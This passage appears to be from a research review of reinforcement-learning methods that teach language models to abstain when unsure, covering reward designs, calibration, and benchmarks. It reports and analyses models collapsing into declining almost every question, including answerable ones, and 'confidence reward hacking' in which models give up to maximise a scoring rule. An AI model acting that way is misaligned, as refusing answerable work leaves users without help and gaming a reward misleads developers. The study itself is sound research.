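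AWA-RL measures the success rate before training, using a version of the model that never abstains. During training, it lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains more often than these measurements predict and raises it when the model abstains less often. TIAR recalculates the success rate from each group of replies.

TIAR has to apply its reward indirectly because GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. This result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages that reply. Suppose a model writes 12 replies to a question: 3 right, 7 wrong and 2 abstentions. Its success rate when it answers is 0.3.

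| | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage with fixed payments | 1.57 | 0.39 | −0.78 |
| Advantage if the abstention score becomes 0.4 | 1.43 | 0.75 | −0.83 |
| Advantage with TIAR | 1.57 | 0.79 | −0.78 |

Raising the score for abstaining also raises the group's average, which reduces the advantage of right answers on the questions where they are rare. When Pan and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. TIAR instead computes advantages from the unchanged scores, then adds 0.4 to the advantage of each abstention.

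A success rate based on a few replies can be badly wrong. If a group contains one wrong answer and otherwise only abstentions, TIAR estimates the success rate at 0 and adds the full 1 point. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, allow for this by calculating how likely it is that the true success rate lies below a threshold, given the number of right and wrong answers. With their default settings, the payment is

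*q* − 0.5,

where *q* is here the probability that the success rate is below 0.5, assuming that all rates were equally likely beforehand. Three right answers and seven wrong ones give a payment of 0.39, close to TIAR's 0.4. A single wrong answer gives only 0.25. CalibraRL also penalises confident errors more heavily. Over two models and three sets of questions, the method reduced average calibration error by 30.8%.

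### Whether the measured payment is needed

Pan and colleagues object that a fixed reward for abstention treats all questions as equally difficult. But the effect of that reward depends on how it compares with the average reward for answering, 2*p* − 1, which already reflects how difficult the question is for this model. Rewarding abstention with 1 − 2*p* leaves the threshold at 0.5 and only doubles the difference between the two choices, from 0.4 to 0.8 points in the example with a success rate of 0.3. The adjustment to the advantage also favours abstention below a success rate of 0.5 and discourages it above, as the fixed rewards do, so it can strengthen their effect but not reverse it.

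TIAR's results offer little evidence that a stronger push helps a model learn faster or more reliably. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR beat fixed rewards on 17 of the 31 question sets in AbstentionBench, about what chance would produce, and average accuracy was practically the same, at 72.6% against 72.7% for fixed rewards. The paper's abstract reports that TIAR had the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but in the detailed results for Llama, which cover one question set per category, TIAR is clearly first in only one.

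All these results come from single training runs, and chance differences between runs may be larger than the effect. TIAR's accuracy on questions about recent events was 54% without the adjustment, 37% with the adjustment at 0.3 of its full strength, and 56% at half strength. AbstentionBench is an awkward test for this purpose because it consists largely of unanswerable questions, which a rater can label without knowing anything about the model.

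Wei and colleagues tested more directly whether measuring what the model knows helps. They asked the model each training question 256 times and marked the question as unknown if every answer was wrong. On unknown questions they gave 1 point for abstaining and −1 for anything else, and they kept TruthRL's fixed rewards for the rest. The score on CRAG, right answers minus wrong ones, fell from 37.2 to 32.7, and the average over four datasets fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned. TIAR's fresh measurements would not have this problem.

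AWA-RL is the best case for measurement. Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate a stronger model's searches, then tested it on three sets of questions that require several searches. The table shows results per 100 questions.

| Payment for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 |
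| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4 | 21.0 | 30.6 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 |

With γ at 0.2, AWA-RL gave 4.1 more right answers than a fixed reward of 0.2, with almost the same number of errors. The advantage disappears at stricter settings. With γ at 0.5, it gave 1.5 more right answers than a fixed reward of 0.4 but 1.7 more wrong ones. The comparison between γ = 1 and a fixed reward of 0.6 is similar. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the measured success rate from that of the adjustments made during training, so either could account for the gain.

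Measuring the abstention reward mattered much more when the researchers skipped the imitation stage. Without that stage, even a fixed reward of 0.05 led the model to abstain on nearly every question, while AWA-RL avoided this. The measured reward may therefore be more useful for keeping training stable than for teaching the model which questions to abstain on, which fixed rewards can already do.

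### Results with stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets, which included trivia, science and mathematics questions.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
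|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward made the model more accurate on HotpotQA, but the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR achieved almost the same accuracy with far better calibration. It also improved discrimination, which the repaired reward models of Leng and colleagues had hardly changed. One likely reason is that RLCR checks each answer against a key, whereas those repairs relied on a reward model's score.

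Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from its reward rather than its prompt, which tells the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When the researchers gave the same prompt to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this reasoning, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

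Calibration was much worse outside the training set, with an error of 0.21. On unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Part of its success on HotpotQA may come from noticing that a paragraph was missing, which a rater could also notice by reading the text. The six other sets are better evidence that it learned to judge its own ability, since some require recalling obscure facts.

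In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. The separate model did just as well on calibration and better on discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR was again ahead on unfamiliar subjects, but only slightly, at 0.60 against 0.55.

A model trained this way still answers every question. Somebody has to choose a cut-off and replace the answers below it with abstentions.

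### Thresholds that the user can set

A model that followed thresholds stated in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would need no such outside rule. Early attempts to train one failed. Jiayun Wu and colleagues varied the stated threshold *t* during training and deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, but their model made about as many errors whatever the threshold. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning from so many thresholds at once. Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every threshold and trained a separate model for each penalty.

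He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to the training procedure instead. Suppose a group consists of four wrong answers and four abstentions. With a threshold of 0.5, each wrong answer loses 1 point, so the scores are 0.5 above or below the average. With a threshold of 0.9, each wrong answer loses 9 points, so the scores are 4.5 above or below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. The advantages are therefore 1 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers in both cases, and the model receives the same training signal for both thresholds.

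After this division, the size of the penalty makes a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

The researchers' method, RLEC, leaves out the division. This creates a new problem, because a threshold of 0.99 carries a penalty of 99 points, and a few such questions could dominate the training. RLEC therefore multiplies all three scores by

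(1 − *t*)^*b*,

which shrinks the largest penalties without moving the threshold. With *t* = 0.9 and *b* = 1, a right answer earns 0.1 points, an error loses 0.9 and an abstention still earns 0. The value of *b* rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first gets strong signals about the different thresholds and later gets more stable ones. When the researchers put the division back, the model again behaved the same at every threshold.

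They trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and HotpotQA, and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL's fixed rewards or with Wu and colleagues' method hardly changed. These results are good evidence that one model can follow different thresholds, although 81% is short of the 90% requested.

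He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, using an outside rule to discard RLCR's answers when its stated confidence was below the threshold *t*. They gave 1 − *t* points for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one, then averaged over ten thresholds. RLCR scored higher with the smaller model (0.235 to 0.214), and RLEC scored higher with the larger one (0.261 to 0.236). RLEC also allows finer control. On competition mathematics it responded to thresholds spaced 0.01 apart, while RLCR's stated confidence came only in steps of 0.1.

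The results are much weaker for obscure facts. On a verified version of SimpleQA, the larger RLEC model got only 8.3% of questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 37 percentage points. A model whose answers were always wrong would fall short by 45. The RLEC model abstained more often than a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, which improved the score from −0.309 to −0.132, but always abstaining would have scored 0. The RLEC model followed thresholds better on problems it could work out than on factual questions like these, where a rater most needs to know what the model has learned.

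### Replies without an answer key

All of these rewards depend on recognising a right answer. Because matching even short answers to a key is error-prone, most of the experiments use another language model as the judge. Wei and colleagues rescored their CRAG results with three different judges, and TruthRL stayed well ahead, with scores from 35.6 to 39.7, so it is unlikely that the model had merely learned to produce answers that one judge favours. Pan and colleagues used a smaller judge, which had matched human annotators 82.3% of the time in an earlier check, and they warn that its mistakes directly affect training.

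A long answer can be partly right. Kalai and colleagues suggest that their theory could count any reply with a false statement as an error, though they would prefer to consider how many errors it contains. The first approach would discourage useful answers. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. With a 1-point penalty for an error, the model would score higher by writing nothing.

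Scoring each claim separately avoids this, since the model can leave out the claims it doubts and keep the rest. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a true claim and −3 for a false one. If leaving a claim out earns 0, including it raises the expected score only when its chance of being true is above 0.6. If their automatic fact-checker accepted one false claim in five, the threshold would drop to 0.5.

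Many requests, such as those for advice or an explanation of a poem, have no answer key. A correct answer can also miss what the user meant. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. Nothing in the question or the reply reveals the mistake. The best response might be to ask what the user meant, but a score for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions doesn't cover that. For such requests, developers still depend on raters or on models that stand in for raters.

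## Training runs that end in blanket abstention

Some models trained with a penalty for errors have learned to decline almost every question, including ones they could still answer. The penalty is meant to teach a model to answer when it is likely enough to be right and to abstain otherwise. Zhang and colleagues saw this blanket abstention when they skipped the imitation stage of AWA-RL.

### How abstention takes over

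In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with two kinds of reward. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the model soon stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose steadily. Under TruthRL's fixed rewards (1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer), abstentions increased rapidly and accuracy fell. The effect was worst with the smallest of three batch sizes, 64 examples per update, where the model reached 100% abstention. Every reply in a group then scores 0, so no reply scores above the group's average and learning stops.

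To find the cause, the researchers sorted the groups of replies by what they contained. Most groups that mixed abstentions with answers had no correct answers. In such a group, an abstention always scores above the group's average, so training makes abstention more likely.

The model should learn to abstain on those questions. Abstaining does harm only if it spreads to questions the model can answer. Gao and colleagues show that these groups are common early in training, but don't explain why the groups' influence spreads.

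### One tendency shared by all questions

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain the spread mathematically. Suppose an error loses 4.5 points, so the answering threshold is 0.82. The model has a 25% chance of being right on each of 80 hard questions and a 95% chance on each of 20 easy ones. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns about 14.5 points in total. Declining everything earns 0, and answering everything loses about 236.

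Now suppose that the model's inclination to answer a question is

*v* = *b* + *w*φ.

The baseline *b* is the same for every question. The confidence signal φ varies by question but stays between 0 and 1, and *w* sets its weight. The model answers with probability *a* = σ(*v*).

An overconfident model starts by answering nearly everything, and its confidence signal barely separates easy questions from hard ones. Most of its answers lose points, so training lowers *b*. This makes the model less likely to answer easy questions as well as hard ones.

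Two forces might be expected to correct this. Answering an easy question still scores better than abstaining, and developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its original version, which answered nearly everything. But both forces fade as answers become rare. For a single question, the push on *v* is

*a*(1 − *a*) × [ *p*(1 + *L*) − *L* − β(*v* − *v*₀) ],

where *p* is the chance of being right, *L* is the error penalty, *v*₀ is the original model's inclination to answer and β is the weight of the pull towards that model. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. It multiplies everything in the brackets, so it weakens the reward signal and the pull towards the original model by the same proportion.

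The pull toward the original model is also too weak to rule out total abstention. If the original model answers 88% of questions, the penalty for never answering is β × −ln(0.12), or about 2.1β. Even with β at 0.05, the top of the usual range, that is only 0.11 points per question, while the model in the example gains roughly 2 points per question by no longer answering. Developers could avoid this by measuring the distance between the original and trained models in the opposite direction, which would make the penalty for never answering infinite.

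The average reward rises from about −2 towards 0, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement and miss the problem. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time.

The model can eventually recover, because training slowly gives the confidence signal more weight until the easy questions stand out. In simulations with penalties of 4 and 4.5, recovery took from about 7,400 to more than 10 million units of training time, depending on the penalty and the quality of the signal.

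### What the collapse requires

In this analysis, the model collapses only if three conditions hold together:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- All questions share a tendency to answer, and the confidence signal that separates them is bounded.
- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

A model that could decide each question separately would not collapse. Each question would have its own *v*, which would settle at

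*v* = *v*₀ + ( *p*(1 + *L*) − *L* ) / β.

With β = 0.01, *v* would rise by 72.5 for an easy question in the example and fall by 312.5 for a hard one, so the model would almost always answer the easy question and almost never answer the hard one. It would wrongly answer or abstain only on questions whose success rate is very close to the threshold.

Language models can't separate questions this cleanly, because they use the same parameters for all of them. But they are far more complicated than a baseline and one confidence signal, and the proofs don't fully cover them. Finding out whether a language model collapses into blanket abstention in practice requires experiments.

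### How normalisation can replace the penalty

GRPO divides the differences between scores by the group's standard deviation. He and colleagues found that this can make a model behave the same at every threshold. Che and colleagues work out which threshold the model learns instead when answers are rare, as in a group with seven abstentions and one answer.

| The one answer | Score | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage |
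|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 |
| Wrong, with a penalty of 1 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.331 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, with a penalty of 4.5 | −4.5 | −0.563 | 1.488 | −2.65 |

The larger penalty increases the standard deviation as much as it increases the difference from the average, so it cancels out. A wrong answer then counts as much as a right one, as if the penalty were 1, and the threshold for answering is 0.5 instead of 0.82. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, training encourages it to answer, even though each answer loses 1.2 points on average under the intended rule.

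This happens only when groups contain fewer than one answer on average. When answers are more common, the penalty still pushes in the intended direction. On questions with a success rate between 0.5 and 0.82, training therefore lowers a high answer rate and raises a very low one. The rate settles at a level that depends on the group size, although the developer meant the penalty to determine it.

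Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by exact calculation and by training a four-parameter component on a signal from a frozen language model. They didn't test it by training a whole language model, because their full-scale runs used a method without the division.

Some developers discard groups in which all replies score the same and sample new ones, but this doesn't prevent the collapse either. If the model answers once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so developers must sample about 125 groups to get one they can use. Each update becomes more informative, but the reward's average push per sampled reply stays the same.

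### Tests on language models

For their full-scale test, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on trivia questions with a threshold of 0.82. The original model got 80% of the training questions right only 15–35% of the time and the other 20% right at least 90% of the time. The first word of each reply had to be one of two words, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering.

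They then measured the model's probability of answering 500 other questions that it usually got right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy training questions but kept everything else the same, including the pull towards the original model. The table shows the median probability.

| Run | Before training | After ten steps | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, three runs | 1.000 | 0.004 to 0.008 | below 0.00002 |
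| The same, control | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7 billion parameters, one run | 0.555 | close to 0 | 1.0 |
| The same, control | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

The smaller model stopped answering within ten steps, although it still got 94–97% of the easy questions right when forced to answer. Since the control runs never collapsed, the penalties on hard questions must have made the model stop answering the easy ones too. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward signal was 0 and the pull towards the original model was practically 0, as the theory predicts. In the control run, the reward signal was still 108.

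The larger model collapsed just as quickly and kept abstaining for about 6,000 steps before it recovered. Its average probability of answering was only 0.65 at the end, so it was probably still declining about a third of the questions. Before training, this model had already declined about half of the questions it could answer, which shows that a model can collapse without starting out overconfident.

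These runs strongly support the mechanism but are weak evidence of how often it occurs. The researchers chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and they used a heavy penalty. They tested only one family of models and only a forced choice at the first word, whereas models usually abstain in their own words.

### Why other runs kept answering

Wei and colleagues' TruthRL and Pan and colleagues' TIAR reduced errors with the same kind of reward, and neither model stopped answering. Che and colleagues point out that both used a penalty of 1, which normalisation leaves unchanged. That explains why the threshold stayed at 0.5, but not why the models kept answering, since the Llama model in *KARL* stopped answering under the same penalty.

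They also suggest that answering every training question may not have lost points, because the developers selected the questions or supplied documents that contained the answers. Wei and colleagues' results for models answering from memory don't fit this well. With a 1-point penalty, their model that answered every CRAG question would have lost 0.14 points per question. If the training questions resembled the test questions, the first condition for collapse held.

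Che and colleagues add that a rising average reward may be a sign of collapse. But the TruthRL model still answered most of the questions it seemed able to answer, whereas a collapsing model would have declined them.

The size of the loss may explain more. With the mixture and penalty that Che and colleagues used, a model that answers everything loses over 2 points per question, many times more than in Wei and colleagues' test. Llama's loss in *KARL* was also small, about 0.17 points per question before training. When losses are this small, other training details may decide the outcome, since Llama abstained on every question only in the run with the smallest batches.

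Small losses of this kind are common on hard factual questions. When AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Che and colleagues infer that training the others with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer would at first push them towards blanket abstention. They assume that each model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a sharp cut-off.

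### Changing the reward for abstention

Gao and colleagues try to prevent the collapse by making the reward for each reply depend on the other replies in the group. If any reply in the group is right, abstentions and wrong answers both score −1. If none is right, abstentions score 1. In the first of two training stages, half of the data has an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which gives no signal in groups that contain only errors and abstentions. The second stage uses the new reward for all the data.

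The table shows results per 100 Natural Questions.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, only instructions | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 |
| Llama, fixed rewards | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, only instructions | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen, fixed rewards | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 6.8 |
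| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 2.1 |

KARL recovered many right answers, but with Qwen it added even more wrong ones. Much of the change may come from a lower answering threshold. In a group of eight where the other seven replies are all answers, abstaining scores better on average only if the chance of being right is below about 0.2, compared with 0.5 under the fixed rewards. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models, but the measure they use, from *Rejection Improves Reliability*, can reward extra errors.

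The first stage has to include a reward for abstention. When the researchers used only the right-or-wrong reward there, Llama stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Llama ended with 55.5% right answers, 44.5% wrong answers and no abstentions, the problem Goldberg had warned about.

### Confidence scores that reward giving up

In the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, a model fails to find a policy that would earn more reward. Under some other reward functions, giving up earns the most reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested several reward functions for models that give an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1.

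Two of the rewards are standard ways of scoring a forecast, and the third is called the Brier-log hybrid. Like RLCR's reward, all three encourage a model to state its confidence honestly. The last two columns give the average score of a model that does so.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | With a 30% chance of being right | With a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | ln *c* | ln(1 − *c*) | −0.61 | −0.61 |
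| Squared error (Brier score) | −(1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Brier-log hybrid | *c* | *c* + ln(1 − *c*) | 0.05 | 0.34 |

A reply of "Unknown" counts as wrong, so with a confidence near 0 it scores about 0 under all three rewards. This is the maximum under the two standard scores, a weakness that Damani and colleagues designed RLCR to avoid. Under the hybrid, an honest attempt scores above 0 on average, and its score rises with the chance of being right.

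Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with each reward on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, and had two other models judge whether it abstained.

| Training | Abstained, by the two judges | Right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% and 3.1% | 32.7% |
| Logarithmic score | 99.9% and 98.6% | 0.1% |
| Squared error | 98.8% and 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.2% and 0.3% | 74.2% |
| RLCR's reward | 1.0% and 1.1% | 70.5% |

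The point that RLCR adds for a right answer was enough to prevent the collapse.

If the squared error counts twice as much as the point for a correct answer, an honest attempt scores *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, where *p* is the chance of being right, so giving up is better when *p* is below 0.5. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with this reward on HotpotQA questions with some of the source texts missing. According to one judge, its abstention rate rose from 1% to 3% on easy questions, from 12% to 32% on medium ones and from 27% to 53% on hard ones. They call this "confidence reward hacking", but it is close to what a developer who wants abstention would try to achieve with a 1-point error penalty.

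The reward alone doesn't predict how a run will end. On DeepMath-103K, training with the same reward left the smaller Qwen2.5 3B with almost no right answers, while Qwen3 4B got 69% of the problems right and abstained on less than 1%.

### Answering first and abstaining afterwards

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the developer applies the threshold only after training. The reward is

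α*y* + 1 − (*y* − *c*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 1, this is RLCR's reward plus a constant. Every reply now contains an answer to score, so the training signal doesn't disappear when confidence is low.

They recommend a value of α above 1. If a model reports its confidence honestly, raising its chance of being right from 0 to 0.1 increases its score by only 0.01 when α is 1, but by 0.11 when α is 2. When α is 0, the same improvement lowers the score by 0.09. In practice, α = 1 has also worked well. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the Qwen2.5 3B model that Tan and colleagues trained got 66.8% right with RLCR's reward and 67.4% with a right-or-wrong reward.

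Che and colleagues tested the repair with α = 2 on the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of high-accuracy questions whose confidence exceeded the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% above the threshold and 94% accuracy. These figures show that the model would answer most of the questions it should, but they don't measure how many wrong answers would also pass the threshold.

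The confidence came from a small added component that read the model's internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would reliably state its confidence in words. RLCR's results are better evidence for that, although its calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions.

The training reward also must not depend on the threshold. In a simulation with a threshold of 0.75, Che and colleagues gave every confidence below it the same score. On questions the model was likely to get wrong, lowering its confidence further below the threshold did not improve its score, so its confidence settled at 0.7499.

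The fix still requires an automatic check of every answer. Che and colleagues limit their claims to cases where such a check exists, because a judge that rewards hedged wording would distort the confidence the model learns to report.

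## Measurements of trained and released models: calibration or a habit of hedging

A model that often replies "I don't know" may have learned which questions it can't answer, or it may only have picked up a habit of declining. Researchers can't tell which from the number of abstentions alone, but they can check whether the model declines mainly the questions it would have got wrong, and whether this still holds on new subjects or under different instructions.

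### Two models that abstain equally often

Suppose three models would each get the same 60 of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all. Models A and B each abstain on 30 questions, but on different ones, while model C abstains on all 100.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions declined | 27 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Known questions declined | 3 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
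| Right answers | 57 | 42 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 13 | 28 | 0 |
| Accuracy when it answers | 81% | 60% | none |
| Guessing rate | 30% | 48% | 0% |
| Honesty score of Yang and colleagues | 81% | 50% | 50% |

The guessing rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it either answered wrongly or abstained on. Model A answered 13 questions wrongly and abstained on 30, so its rate is 13/43, or about 30%.

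Model B declines 30% of both the known and the unknown questions, so its abstentions don't depend on whether a question is known. With a 1-point penalty for errors, it scores 42 − 28 = 14 points. It would have scored 20 by answering everything, and Model A scores 44.

The guessing rate correctly ranks A above B, but it ranks C, which is useless, above both. Model B could also lower its rate simply by declining more often out of habit. If it declined 90% of the questions at random, it would give about 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and its guessing rate would fall to 4/94, or about 4%.

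Knowing the number of right answers as well would expose both of these cases, but it isn't always enough. A model D could give 57 right answers and 13 wrong ones and abstain 30 times, exactly like A. If D would have got 24 of the 30 declined questions right, it knows much more than A but abstains practically at random. Nobody could tell A and D apart without making them answer the questions they declined.

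### Forcing answers to declined questions

In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) first let a model answer or decline each question, then repeat only the declined questions with an instruction to always answer. This sorts all the questions into four groups, according to whether the model initially declined and whether its answer, given freely or under instruction, was right.

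The Refusal Index, estimated from these counts, is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated.

One run shows whether a model declined a question but not how likely it was to do so. The researchers therefore assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's inclination to decline and one for its difficulty. The model declines if the first score is above some cut-off, and its answer is wrong if the second is above another. If the scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ, the four counts determine ρ, and

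Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

Model A's counts give a ρ of about 0.89 and an index of about 0.88. Model B's index is 0. The method needs both answers and abstentions, so it can't assess model C.

To check this shortcut, the researchers directly estimated the probability of declining by asking each question 100 times, then used it to compute an AUROC for each model. The index had a correlation of 0.85 with these AUROCs.

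They tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA. The table shows six of them, with guessing rates calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Right | Declined | Guessing rate | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 7% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 5% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5% | 74% | 22% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 91% | 0.28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5% | 71% | 25% | 0.15 |
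| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 55% | 0.12 |

All 16 models scored between 0.12 and 0.52, so their abstentions were related to their errors, but much less closely than model A's. Qwen2.5 72B and GLM-4.5-Air show why the second run is necessary. They had the same accuracy and almost the same guessing rate, but Qwen was far better at declining the questions it would have got wrong.

The index measures only which questions a model declines, not whether it declines too often. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares the top score even though it declined 93% of the questions. GPT-4.1 declines too rarely. It gave far more right answers than Haiku, but with a 1-point penalty for each error it would score −26 per 100 questions, compared with −3 for Haiku.

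The scoring could inflate the results of models that often decline. If a model still refuses to answer in the second run, the researchers count its reply as wrong, so an abstention on a question it can answer looks justified. They write that most models rarely refused in the second run. The estimates are also imprecise for models with few right answers. Haiku's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.63. The entry for Google's Gemma 3 12B must contain a mistake, because its score of 0.25 lies outside its own interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

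### New instructions and new material

The researchers also varied the first run's instructions, using four prompts that urged increasing caution. Each prompt included ten sample questions with replies, of which zero to six were abstentions. Across five models, the share of declined questions varied between prompts by an average of 39% of its mean, but the index varied by only 9%. The index varied most for Gemma, at 23%.

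A cautious prompt therefore made these models abstain more often without making them much better at choosing when. One would expect this if the prompt lowers the cut-off for abstaining but doesn't change how the model ranks questions. It also means a developer can't fix poor discrimination by telling a model to be careful.

Pan and colleagues also tested five models on new questions generated from Wikipedia. The average index was 0.48, so the ability wasn't limited to SimpleQA. It held up, with an average of 0.56, when the prompt included a text with false statements, such as that water freezes at 100°C. The average fell to 0.24 when the prompt contained documents that contradicted each other and to 0.32 when the text lacked the answer. The questions in these last two tests had no right answer to score, so the researchers mixed them half and half with the Wikipedia questions, which makes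 the two figures harder to interpret.

Models' rankings relative to one another were less stable. On a scale where 1 means that every test ranks the models in the same order and random rankings average 0.25, the index scored 0.47 across eight tests, while plain accuracy scored 0.87. After the researchers removed the effects of accuracy and of how often the models declined to answer, the index scored 0.49 and rival measures scored 0.30 to 0.39. Still, a good result on one set of questions is only a rough guide to results on another. Similarly, in the fine-tuning studies, models trained with abstention labels kept only part of their advantage on unfamiliar subjects.

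Accuracy explained only about 24% of the differences in the index, and model size didn't predict it well. The developer seemed to matter more. The two Claude models had the highest scores, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models all scored lower than their accuracy would suggest. The researchers infer that training methods and data matter more than size, but the 16 models include only a few from each developer.

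### Questions that nobody could answer

AbstentionBench, the best-known test of abstention, mostly measures whether models abstain on questions that are unanswerable as posed, rather than on questions whose answers they don't know. Kirichenko and colleagues built it from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have a false premise, some depend on personal opinion and some lack essential details. To make more of the last kind, the researchers deleted everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems.

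The main score is the share of these questions on which a model abstains. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so the researchers also checked what share of each model's abstentions were appropriate. That share was generally high. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

No model did well on every set of questions. Scores ranged from almost perfect on a small set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on medical cases with missing details. Larger models were no better. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average score. Models that solved more school mathematics problems were also better at noticing when information was missing, but on questions about events after the end of their training text, the more accurate models abstained less.

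These results provide little evidence about whether a model can recognize what it doesn't know, because a model might learn to spot such defects perfectly and still guess when asked which state has the rodeo hall of fame.

For example, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to handle unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, they scored its replies as follows.

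| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | none exists | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing |

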